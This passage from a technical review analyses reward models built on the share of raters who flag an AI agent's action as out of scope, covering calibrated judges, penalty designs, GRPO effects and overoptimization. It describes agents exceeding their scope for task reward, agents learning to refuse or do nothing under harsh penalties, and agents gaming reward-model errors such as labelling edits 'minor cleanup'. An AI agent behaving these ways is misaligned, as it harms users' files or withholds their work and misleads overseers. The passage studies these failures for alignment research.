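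Fang and colleagues attribute that model's weakness to missing information in the data. If every mean and standard deviation doubled, the predicted preferences would stay the same, so comparisons alone cannot determine how large the standard deviations are. They add two yes-or-no labels for each response: whether its quality meets a low threshold and whether it meets a high one. Together, these labels determine the mean and standard deviation. With them, the reward stayed stable throughout reinforcement learning. Choosing responses by a pessimistic estimate, the mean minus some of the standard deviation, also gave better results.

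A developer could ask scope raters two questions: whether an action went beyond the request at all, and whether it went seriously beyond it. Suppose 40% of raters say an extra edit went beyond the request and 10% say it went seriously beyond, while the shares for a deletion are 40% and 35%. If opinions follow a bell curve and the two thresholds are at 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 1/(z₁ − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal quantiles of the two shares. This is 1/(−0.253 + 1.282), or 0.97, for the edit and 1/(−0.253 + 0.385), or 7.6, for the deletion. Both actions have a flag fraction of 0.4, but opinions about the deletion are much more spread out.

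A bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly describes the ratings of a panel split into two firm camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows predicted distributions to have several peaks, and multiple peaks are more common when human raters disagree more.

### Judges trained to predict the vote

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on human answers to act as judges. They trained one version on the most common answer and another on the distribution of answers. Their full method also shifts each label slightly during training, toward whatever the model currently fits worst, so that the model does not memorize the noise of a small panel. The table gives the KL divergence from the human distribution for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better.

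| Dataset | Most common answer | Distribution | Distribution with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.715 | 0.334 | 0.324 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.742 | 0.271 | 0.243 |
| SummEval (summary ratings) | 0.743 | 0.639 | 0.525 |
| MT-Bench (chat preferences) | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.675 |

Accuracy stayed within a percentage point on every dataset. Training on the distribution helped most on the sentence pairs, which had five annotators each. On the chat preferences, it made no difference by itself. Some of those comparisons may have just one rater, whose vote amounts to a hard label. Recalibrating the judge trained on the most common answer might have closed part of the gap, as it did for Bisharat and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

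Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, asked how best to spend a fixed number of votes. Their judge reads a request and two responses, then writes out the probability that a rater would prefer the second response. They trained it in two ways, each with 50,000 votes:

- **Supervised training** used 5,000 requests with ten votes each. The judge learned to write the fraction of votes for the second response.
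- **Reinforcement learning** used 50,000 requests with one vote each. The judge wrote a probability q and received a reward that depended on the vote y.

Here, reinforcement learning trains the judge, not an agent. One version used the Brier reward, 1 − (q − y)². Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the judge's expected reward is highest when it reports the true share, even though it is trained only on single votes. Another version used the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the actual vote and capped the penalty for extreme errors. Both versions gave the lowest reward to an answer with no readable probability.

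All the votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered each time in the role of a randomly chosen persona. The test set had 1,000 requests with ten votes each. The table shows results for two base models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Squared error is measured against the ten-vote fraction.

| Judge | Squared error, Gemma | Squared error, Qwen | Calibration error, Gemma | Calibration error, Qwen |
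|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, using its token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Untrained, with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| Supervised | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.134 |
| Supervised, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.147 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.102 |

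The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error on both models. Li and colleagues write that their methods beat the baselines on all metrics, but temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, again did well. On Gemma it had the lowest calibration error and a lower squared error than supervised training.

The squared error is a better guide to how well a judge predicts a divided vote than the Brier scores Li and colleagues also report. If they had computed the Brier scores from individual votes, each judge's score would exceed its squared error by the same amount, the average variance of the votes. On Gemma the difference ranges from about 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably scored against the majority verdict. The calibration error probably uses the same reference, which penalizes a judge for being uncertain when raters are divided.

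Even the best judge, with a squared error of 0.076, was typically off by about 28 percentage points. Sampling noise in the ten-vote fractions can account for at most 0.025 of that squared error. A reward model with errors this large would often fail to distinguish an action that 5% of raters flag from one that 40% flag.

Li and colleagues credit the success of reinforcement learning to its training on ten times as many different requests. That fits the earlier theory, in which precision depends on the total number of votes, but the experiment also changed the training method. The supervised loss may have hurt performance because it treats the fraction as text. If the label is 0.4, the judge can be penalized as much for writing 0.3 as for writing 0.9, whereas the Brier reward accounts for how far off the answer is. The results therefore do not show that single votes are better than fractions,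 but they do suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should consider collecting one vote on each of many actions.

The judges also learned from one language model's imitation of a crowd, and a real crowd may vote differently. Li and colleagues tested them on human votes only by measuring how often they agreed with the majority of three annotators on another dataset. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with that majority on 73.2% of items, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. It remains unknown whether the Gemma judge's probabilities match human vote shares.

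### Several reward functions instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues replace the single reward function with several weighted ones. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that give one response the higher reward have a combined weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 14 of 20 raters prefer Action B (reporting the configuration problem) to Action A (editing the shared file), functions with 70% of the weight should give Action B the higher reward.

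This preserves patterns that a single averaged reward cannot represent. Suppose an agent that finds the configuration problem can fix it, report it or ask for permission, and that raters fall into three equal groups:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of raters | fix | report | ask |
| One third of raters | report | ask | fix |
| One third of raters | ask | fix | report |

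Two thirds of raters prefer fixing to reporting, two thirds prefer reporting to asking, and two thirds prefer asking to fixing. No single reward function can reproduce these majorities, because fixing would need a higher reward than reporting, reporting a higher reward than asking, and asking a higher reward than fixing. A Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three options the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair. Three reward functions, one for each group of raters, match every vote exactly.

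Circular preferences may be rare in disputes about scope, but separate reward functions also have a more practical benefit. Each one ranks actions consistently, so a developer can train an agent on each and let users choose between a strict agent and a permissive one, whereas an averaged reward produces one agent for everybody.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one by adding reward models one at a time, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat what they call the single-reward limit, and the gains tapered off around six.

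That limit is easy to beat. It is the error of a reward function that predicts the majority's choice with certainty, which is 0.3², or 0.09, for a 70-to-30 split. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% for that pair and have no error. The comparison therefore does not show that several reward functions predict votes better than one model trained on vote shares.

The learned functions also need not correspond to real groups of people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different mixtures of viewpoints produce the same vote shares, and their method does not use the raters' identities. If applied to scope flags, the method would not distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who are each unsure. A developer who wants to know whether the same people object to file edits and to deletions has to record who cast each vote.

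### A third class for disputed items

Adding a middle category is a simpler way to keep some of the disagreement. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that label text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy of whoever runs the application. Developers can count these items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

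The table shows the 4-billion-parameter version's F1 scores on four test sets, with and without the third class. F1 combines the share of unsafe items the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Test set | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
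| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |

The test sets follow different policies, and a model with two classes must apply one boundary to all of them. The third class helps a developer who knows which mode suits the application, but with the wrong mode, the model does worse than one with two classes.

A flag fraction could serve the same purpose as a third class, with more flexibility. A developer could block every action with a predicted fraction above 0.2 in a strict product and above 0.6 in a permissive one, or choose other cutoffs later. With three classes, actions with predicted fractions of 0.25 and 0.55 might both be labeled "controversial", which would hide the difference between them. However, a third class needs no calibrated probabilities and is easier to explain to users.

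Qwen3Guard's third class, "controversial", came from disagreement between models, so it did not come from split human votes either. The Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair leaned toward "unsafe" and the other toward "safe", and labeled an item "controversial" when the two gave conflicting verdicts. The label therefore marks items near the models' decision boundary, and people might also disagree about some items far from it.

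The Qwen Team also used the guard model as a reward for a small chat model. One reward was 1 for "safe" and 0 for both "controversial" and "unsafe". Without step-by-step reasoning, the chat model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set that consisted mostly of harmful requests. With a reward that also scored helpfulness and penalized refusals, the rate was 5.3%, and an independent safety model still rated 98.1% of the responses safe. No run isolated the effect of scoring "controversial" as zero, but refusals more likely rose because the first reward gave no credit for helpfulness. An agent rewarded only for staying within scope would have the same incentive to do nothing.

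### Gaps in the evidence on scope votes

It appears that no research paper describes a reward model trained on the share of raters who flagged an agent's action as out of scope. A developer may have trained one without publishing it.

The closest experiment on agents uses rules instead of raters. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines a reward equal to task success minus λ times the number of tool calls that a rule-based gate would deny. The agent did not train on this reward directly. In one version, it learned from successful runs with no denied calls, so λ never had to be set. A comparison version kept every successful run, including 71 with a denied call. In 26 of those, the gate had denied a change that the user had requested. Such a gate either allows or denies each call, so it cannot represent a contested action.

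Researchers who train reward models for agents that operate computers may filter out disputed cases. *OSReward* (2026) used 96,600 "agreement-filtered" examples in its supervised training stage. If that filter removes examples that divide people, the model will have had little chance to learn to recognize contested actions.

The case for scope fractions therefore depends on inference at several points. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the flag fraction, whatever the votes are about. But the claim that a model can predict from a tool call and its context how many people would object is an inference from votes on text and images, where models often got the average level of disagreement right but were worse at predicting where it occurred. It is also an inference that the predictions would stay calibrated on actions no rater has seen. The evidence that such a reward would train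 a better agent is weaker still, since it comes mainly from one small experiment with a chat model.

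## How policy optimization treats borderline actions

Even when a reward model predicts flag fractions perfectly, what an agent does with a contested action also depends on how the developer turns the prediction into a reward and how the training algorithm uses that reward. We assume for now that the predictions are exact, and set aside the separate problem that training also exploits errors in them.

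### Choosing the penalty weight

The simplest design subtracts a penalty in proportion to the predicted flag fraction q:

R = task reward − λq

The penalty weight λ is the amount of task reward the developer would give up to prevent an objection that is sure to happen. If the raters resemble the agent's users, λq is the expected harm from an objection, measured in task reward, which is a good argument for a linear penalty.

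In the failing-test example, the flag fraction is 0.40 for Action A, which also edits the shared configuration file, and 0.05 for Action B, which only reports the problem. Suppose the task reward is 1.0 for Action A and 0.7 for Action B, because Action A repairs more. The rewards are then:

- Action A: 1.0 − 0.40λ
- Action B: 0.7 − 0.05λ

Action A earns more if 0.35λ is less than 0.3, which means λ below about 0.86.

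A policy that only maximizes expected reward always chooses the action with the higher reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that, for rewards learned from comparisons, the best policy without regularization puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. At λ = 0.85 the agent always edits the shared file, and at λ = 0.86 it never does. The fraction of raters who flag the edit helps determine where this switch happens, but a fraction of 40% does not make the agent hold back 40% of the time.

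Proportional restraint would not clearly be better. Suppose 40% of users would object to the edit and the agent makes it for a random 60% of users. Then 24% of users get an edit they object to, and another 24% miss one they would have welcomed. The agent would do better to ask. Suppose it has a third action, which is to fix the test and ask before touching the configuration. The delay lowers the task reward to 0.85, and 5% of raters flag the action. Asking then beats Action B at any λ and Action A once λ exceeds 0.43.

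### KL regularization

Many training methods include KL regularization, a penalty of strength β for moving the policy away from its starting model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, give the policy that maximizes reward under this penalty:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same formula, though their β is the inverse of this one. For two actions, it becomes

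log(π(A) / π(B)) = log(π₀(A) / π₀(B)) + (R_A − R_B) / β

If the starting model is equally likely to take either action, the first term on the right is zero. With β = 0.1, the probability of Action A is then σ(3 − 3.5λ), where σ is the sigmoid function. The table shows how often the trained agent takes Action A.

| Penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as under majority labels | over 99.9% | 95% | 57% |
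| λ = 0.5 | over 99.9% | 78% | 53% |
| λ = 1 | 0.7% | 38% | 49% |
| λ = 2 | under 0.1% | 2% | 40% |

The policy now changes gradually with λ, but its probabilities still match the vote only by coincidence. With λ = 0.74 and β = 0.1, the agent takes Action A 60% of the time, which is the share of raters who accept it. With the same λ and β = 0.01, it takes Action A 98% of the time.

The first row assumes a reward model that reproduces the majority verdict exactly. As calculated earlier, a model that cannot memorize its labels instead learns 0.317 for Action A from fresh panels of five raters and 0.174 from panels of 21. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the agent then takes Action A 46% of the time with panels of five and 78% with panels of 21, compared with 38% when the reward model predicts the true fraction. Larger panels therefore make the agent take Action A more often, although the raters' opinions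 have not changed.

How often the trained model takes Action A also depends on the starting model. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of Action A by 0.61. A model that began by taking Action A 90% of the time ends at 85%, and one that began at 10% ends at 6%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a model that never gives a response before training never gives it afterward, however many people prefer it.

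Rewards learned from comparisons lead to even more one-sided policies. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that if a share p of raters prefers a response, the optimal policy gives it a weight proportional to p raised to the power 1/β. The paper reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80-to-20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999-to-0.0001 split in the policy. If 14 of 20 raters think Action B respects the request better, an agent trained only on this comparison at the same β takes Action B 99.98% of the time.

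Slocum and colleagues propose an extra reward for varied outputs. At the right strength, it makes the policy's probabilities match the raters' preferences. That seems useful for a chatbot answering questions of opinion, but it is less useful for an agent deciding whether to edit someone's files, because similar users would get different treatment at random.

### The jump at half the votes

Under hard labels, the agent's behavior changes abruptly when the share of raters who flag an action passes one half. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and a reward model that reproduces its labels, the agent takes Action A 95% of the time if 9 of 20 raters flag it (hard label 0), but 0.1% of the time if 11 do (hard label 1). If the labels are flag fractions instead, the same two additional flags lower the rate from 27% to 12%.

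A smaller λ would shrink the jump, but it would also shrink the penalty for actions that all twenty raters flag.

### One rater's verdict as the reward

Instead of using the fraction, a developer could subtract λ whenever one randomly drawn rater flags the action. The expected penalty is still λq, so the expected reward doesn't change, but the variance rises by λ²q(1 − q). For Action A at λ = 1, this increase is 0.24, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.49. The expected rewards of the two actions differ by only 0.05, so it would take about 460 samples of each to make that gap twice its standard error. Averaging several verdicts would reduce the noise, as a larger panel does for a flag fraction.

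Equal expected rewards lead to equal training only if the algorithm uses the rewards unchanged. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Many versions then divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that in a group of two, this division keeps only the sign of the difference.

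In the example, this can reverse the direction of training. At λ = 1, Action B has the higher expected reward, 0.65 against 0.60. But with single verdicts, Action A gets the higher reward in 62% of comparisons. This happens whenever its rater accepts it (60%) and when the raters flag both actions (2%). Groups of two would therefore push the policy toward Action A with single verdicts and toward Action B with fractions. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports a related bias. When outcomes were random, dividing by the standard deviation pushed models toward overconfident predictions, while skipping the division gave roughly unbiased updates.

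The division can also erase the size of a graded penalty. Suppose a group of four contains two attempts with Action A and two with Action B, and nothing else affects the reward. After standardization, the Action A attempts score +1 and the Action B attempts score −1, whether λ is 0 or 0.5. The penalty has no effect until it changes which action is ahead, at λ = 0.86. In large groups with only these two rewards, a KL strength of 0.1 is also too weak to balance the standardized scores, so at λ = 0.5 the agent would end up taking Action A every time instead of 78% of the time.

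Attempts in real training differ in other ways, such as whether the test passes, so some information about the penalty's size remains. But the division can still work against safety. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for vehicle trajectories, found that it gives less weight to groups containing unsafe attempts, because their rewards vary most. A developer who wants a graded penalty should probably leave the division out.

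### Linear, threshold and log-odds rewards

The developer also has to choose how the reward depends on q. The table compares four options before any weighting by λ. Higher numbers are better for the agent.

| Flag fraction | Linear, −q | Threshold at 0.5 | Log-odds of acceptance | Log of the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.001 | 0 | 6.91 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 4.60 | −0.010 |
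| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 2.94 | −0.051 |
| 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.41 | −0.511 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | −1 | −0.41 | −0.916 |
| 0.95 | −0.95 | −1 | −2.94 | −2.996 |

A threshold reward has the same jump as majority labels, wherever the developer sets the threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would penalize Action A, but as heavily as an action that every rater flags.

The log-odds reward, log((1 − q) / q), is almost linear in the middle but steep at both ends. Its values at flag fractions of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by 2.3, nearly as much as the 2.5 between 0.05 and 0.40. With a linear reward, these differences are 0.009 and 0.35. Most people consider a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 trivial, but not a rise from 0.05 to 0.40.

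Using log-odds can distort the trade-off with task reward. If the developer scales the log-odds so that Actions A and B are still 0.35 apart, actions with flag fractions of 0.001 and 0.01 are 0.32 apart. The agent would then give up 0.3 of task reward, the whole advantage of Action A over Action B, to reduce the share of raters who object from 1% to 0.1%.

Log-odds also magnify small prediction errors near zero. If the model predicts 0.02 instead of 0.01, the log-odds reward is off by 0.70, but if it predicts 0.41 instead of 0.40, the error is only 0.04. A panel of twenty raters cannot distinguish 0.001 from 0.01, so differences between predictions that low mostly reflect how the model extrapolates. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that logarithmic rewards turn noise in a predicted probability into bias and extra variance, while a linear reward passes the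 noise on unchanged.

There is little experimental evidence. *ZYN* (2023), which scores text by asking a language model a yes-or-no question, offers both the probability and its log-odds as rewards and recommends choosing between them for each task. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) includes a small direct comparison, in which a small student model is trained to write answers that a stronger teacher model will attribute to itself. Each reward is a function of p, the probability that the teacher claims the answer as its own. The table shows the improvement in the student's accuracy in percentage points.

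| Reward | Math | Programming | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, log p | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Log-odds | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| Probability, p | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, p above 0.5 | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The yes-or-no verdict did worst on average and the log probability did best. Each reward had only one training run per subject, and the standard errors of the means are about two points, so we can't distinguish the other two rewards. These runs used GRPO with standardization and had no separate task reward to trade off against.

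For scope, the counterpart of the log probability is the log of the acceptance rate, log(1 − q), shown in the table's last column. The resulting penalty is nearly linear in q when few raters flag an action and becomes severe when almost all of them do. This seems to fit scope better than log-odds because tiny differences between routine actions barely affect it. If λ equals β, it also comes closest to proportional restraint, since training then multiplies each action's weight by the share of raters who accept it. Nobody appears to have tested it on scope labels.

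### RLBFF and its log-odds reward

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is the clearest large-scale use of a log-odds reward. It trains a reward model to take a prompt, a response and a principle, such as "clarity", and predict whether the response satisfies the principle. The reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No). If the reward model is biased toward "Yes", it adds roughly the same bonus to every response, and GRPO cancels that bonus by subtracting the group's average reward.

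They also argue that log-odds usefully emphasize clear cases. In a simulation with groups of 16 responses, they measured how strongly each response would affect a GRPO update. Responses with P(Yes) below 0.01 had 3.4 times the average influence under log-odds and 1.9 times under plain probability. Responses with P(Yes) between 0.1 and 0.9 had 0.73 times the average influence under log-odds and 0.83 times under plain probability. With randomly drawn yes-or-no verdicts, every response had about the same influence.

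Because of the curve's shape, when all the responses in a group are good, most score below the group's average and only the best few gain probability. When all are bad, most gain probability and only the worst lose it. Wang and colleagues think this helps the policy refine good answers when it has them and explore when it doesn't.

These arguments apply poorly to scope. Flag fractions are collected because of contested actions, but those actions lie in the middle range, where log-odds reduce their influence. Wang and colleagues also note that the ideal response is the same under either reward, because log-odds rise whenever the probability does. That holds only when the reward has no other part. Once the developer adds a task reward, the shape of the penalty affects which action earns the highest total reward.

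Their numbers also don't show how annotators split. To avoid training on one person's subjective view, they kept a principle only if all the other annotators of the same response had mentioned something similar, which cut about 1.2 million extracted principles to 100,000. They also removed principles that a response met only "partially". The remaining labels are yes or no, so P(Yes) measures the model's confidence and is not trained to match the share of people who would agree. A similar filter for a scope reward would discard many of the contested actions.

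Training with this method raised the Arena Hard v2 score of Qwen3-32B, a chat model, from 44.0 to 55.6. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, the score reached 47.5. The two reward models differed in both their training labels and the form of the reward, so the result does not show that log-odds caused the gain.

### Adding penalties over a long task

When a long task includes several contested actions, the developer needs a rule for combining their penalties. If 20% of raters flag each of five actions, the share who object to at least one depends on how much the objections overlap.

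| Who objects | Share who object at least once |
|---|---|
| Different raters each time | 1.0 |
| Raters decide independently for each action | 0.67 |
| The same raters each time | 0.2 |

The five fractions add up to 1.0, which is the expected number of objections per rater in all three cases. This equals the share of raters who object at least once only if nobody objects twice. The sum is reasonable if a user minds five unwanted edits five times as much as one. If one overreach spoils the whole task for a user, the developer needs the share who object at least once, which requires recording who cast each vote.

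Summing the fractions over a long task can penalize many routine actions more than one action that most raters flag. One hundred routine actions, each flagged by 1% of raters, add up to 1.0, more than a single deletion that 95% flag. If 3% of raters mistakenly flag each action, a 40-step task collects a penalty of 1.2 from errors alone. An agent could reduce this penalty by skipping useful checks or combining several edits into one command. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding up step-by-step rewards from learned models often made training collapse. Ignoring fractions below a small threshold, such as 0.05, would remove most of the penalty for routine actions.

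Treating objections as independent also means that an agent that has already overreached several times is penalized less for doing so again. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.20 for the first of the five actions but only 0.08 for the fifth, because most of the raters who would object to the fifth have already objected to an earlier one. Using the log of the acceptance rate avoids this. Each action then adds a penalty of 0.22 wherever it comes in the task, and the total is the negative logarithm of the chance that a rater accepts all five, assuming independence.

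*TraCeS* (2025) uses a similar product to learn from one label per run. Its model gives each step a factor for how much that step lowers the predicted chance that the run is free of violations, and multiplies the factors to get the chance for the whole run. This could let raters judge whole tasks instead of separate tool calls, though the model would have to infer from their votes which step they objected to.

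Another option is to penalize only the worst action. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) record the highest level of authority an agent uses during a task, separately for six kinds of authority, such as changing files or reading secrets. For the five actions above, a rule like this gives a penalty of 0.2. But after one action that 40% of raters flag, further actions that 40% or fewer flag would add no penalty. Tu and Tu also include a capped penalty for individual steps, which partly addresses this problem.

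The developer can also end the run. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) describes three rules for a survival game in which killing a harmless animal, for example, loses the agent 10 points. The run stops at the first violation, stops at the fourth, or continues with a penalty each time. With flag fractions, a run could stop when their sum exceeds a set limit, which might happen after one flagrant action or several mildly contested ones.

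### The case for graded penalties

Under majority labels, an action that 9 of 20 raters flag carries no penalty, so an agent may repeat it thousands of times. A graded penalty, which rises with the share of raters who flag an action, reflects those minority objections and doesn't jump when the share passes half.

Graded penalties also encourage the agent to look for less contentious ways to do the same work. Suppose the agent could repair the configuration in a separate copy for the user to review. If this option earned the same task reward as Action A but only 20% of raters flagged it, it would score higher than Action A at any positive λ. With majority labels, the two would score the same.

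Penalties can reduce overreach without making an agent useless, although the experiments that show this used fixed rules instead of raters' votes. Tu and Tu trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 terminal and tool-use tasks, with a penalty that grew the further the agent exceeded the authority the task needed. Excess-authority events fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of test runs, and the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. These figures are for the best of three training runs. On a smaller test set, the other two reached about 86% safe success, compared with 97.6% for the best and 61.7% for the untrained model.

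Li and Shi trained a model of similar size on real shell commands. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each destructive action reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per task. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. Encouragingly, the agent took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not simply stopped acting. But with success this low, the experiment provides little evidence about agents that could finish the job by breaking a rule.

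### When task reward buys a violation

The main objection to any penalty of this kind is that a large enough task reward can outweigh it. Suppose an agent can finish a task only by deleting a folder that 95% of raters would say is off limits. Finishing earns a task reward of 1.0. Stopping to explain the problem earns 0, and 5% of raters flag it. At λ = 1, deleting the folder earns 0.05 after the penalty and stopping earns −0.05, so without regularization the agent always deletes the folder. Majority labels barely help, since both options then earn 0 after the penalty.

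Any λ above 1.11 would make stopping the better choice in this task, but another task might offer a larger reward. A high λ also discourages mildly contested actions. At λ = 2 and β = 0.1, the agent takes Action A only 2% of the time, although most raters accept it.

Tu and Tu's reward has the same weakness in principle, because it weights task success three times as heavily as excess authority. Their agent still learned restraint, probably because each task could be completed by permitted means, so the agent rarely had to choose between success and staying within its authority. Users' requests can't always be completed by permitted means.

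A heavy penalty can also teach the agent to do nothing. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the flag fractions of its actions add up to 0.3 per attempt. At λ = 1, trying earns 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 on average, while doing nothing earns 0. When Li and Shi removed the reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They address this by pairing the penalty with a reward for the compliant alternative and showing the model a few examples of that alternative early in training. For scope, the developer could give a small bonus for asking when a request is unclear. Tu and Tu similarly reward agents for correctly referring a decision to a person.

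The other main objection is that a penalty based only on the flag fraction ignores severity.

### Severity weights and hard limits

Adding a severity weight w addresses the second objection. The penalty becomes λwq, which is close to the expected harm, or the chance that a user objects times the damage if they do. If w is 1 for a spelling correction and 10 for a permanent deletion, and 20% of raters flag each, the penalties are 0.2λ and 2λ. The developer still has to choose the weights, and the task reward can exceed the penalty.

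Hard limits deal with that problem more directly. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against trading violations for reward and favors a strict order in which the agent minimizes violations before considering reward. A strict order would be far too cautious if applied literally to flag fractions, because the agent would choose an action that 4% of raters flag over one that 5% flag, however much more useful the second was. A hard limit therefore works better when it covers only the clearest violations.

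*Plan-R1* builds a hard limit by multiplying a graded reward by a gate that falls to zero when the agent breaks a rule. In the folder example, a gate like this would give the forbidden deletion a higher reward (0) than stopping to explain (−0.05). The reward for crossing the limit has to be lower than the reward for any honest failure. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proposes a stricter version, in which every step after a safety violation earns the same fixed reward of zero or less, so the agent cannot make up for the violation with later good work.

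A developer could also use a very large penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calculates how large it must be for every optimal policy to be safe. The required penalty is

(cost of asking + cost of oversight) / ((1 − γ)η)

where γ is the discount on future rewards and η is the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. If the two costs add up to 0.05, γ is 0.95 and η is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 10. This bound weighs the penalty only against the costs of oversight, so a reward for finishing the task would raise it. It also depends on η. If an unsafe policy can violate the rule arbitrarily rarely, no finite penalty is large enough to guarantee safety. A λ of 10 would rule out nearly every contested action, so the large penalty should apply only above the limit.

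A limit creates a new cliff, but the developer can put it at a flag fraction of 0.8 or 0.9, where almost all raters object, and keep a graded penalty below it. A limit on the fraction alone would still allow a permanent deletion that only 20% of raters flag, so the limit should be lower for more severe actions. For example, the agent might have to ask before any irreversible action that more than 5% of raters would flag.

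## How optimization erodes calibration

A reward model can be calibrated to raters on a test set and still mispredict how many of them would flag the trained agent's actions. Training makes high-scoring actions more common. Some actions score high because few raters would flag them, others because the reward model underestimates how many would. As training continues, actions with underestimated flag rates may make up a growing share of what the agent does. The ratings can also go out of date as raters, their instructions and the product change.

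### Selecting the lowest prediction

Suppose an agent produces 16 versions of Action A, the repair that also edits a shared configuration file. The versions differ only in details, and 40% of raters would flag each one. The reward model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 16 errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest prediction averages about 0.22. That is 0.18 below the true share of raters who would object, even though the model has no bias on any single version.

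| Versions compared | Average understatement by the lowest prediction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.18 |
| 64 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

This can change which action gets the higher reward. With exact predictions and a penalty weight of 1, Action A earned 0.60 and Action B, which only reports the problem, earned 0.65. The version of Action A with the lowest prediction now earns about 0.78. Action B's reward can't exceed 0.70, because only 5% of raters flag it and the predicted share can't go below zero. Selection therefore favors contested actions over those that nearly everyone accepts.

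If the versions' true flag fractions differ, part of the apparent advantage is real. Suppose those fractions also have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest prediction is then about 0.25 below the average, and half of that gap is error. Raters would flag the chosen action less often than one picked at random, but more often than the score suggests.

Good calibration on a test set does not rule this out, because the version that scores best in its group is not a typical action. Predictions of 0.22 could be right on average across the test set but too low for the best-scoring versions.

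Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, though it does not simply keep the best of 16. A reward model's errors are usually repeatable, so they don't cancel out over many updates as purely random errors mostly would. If the reward model predicts fewer objections whenever the agent calls an edit "minor cleanup", the agent can learn to use that phrase every time.

### Evidence of overoptimization

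Overoptimization means continuing to train after higher scores stop bringing better behavior. In the classic experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, which let them measure the true reward, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting model.

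For best-of-n selection, where the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives a formula equivalent to

gain in true reward = a√K − bK

where K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at K = (a/2b)². At four times that divergence, nothing is left of it.

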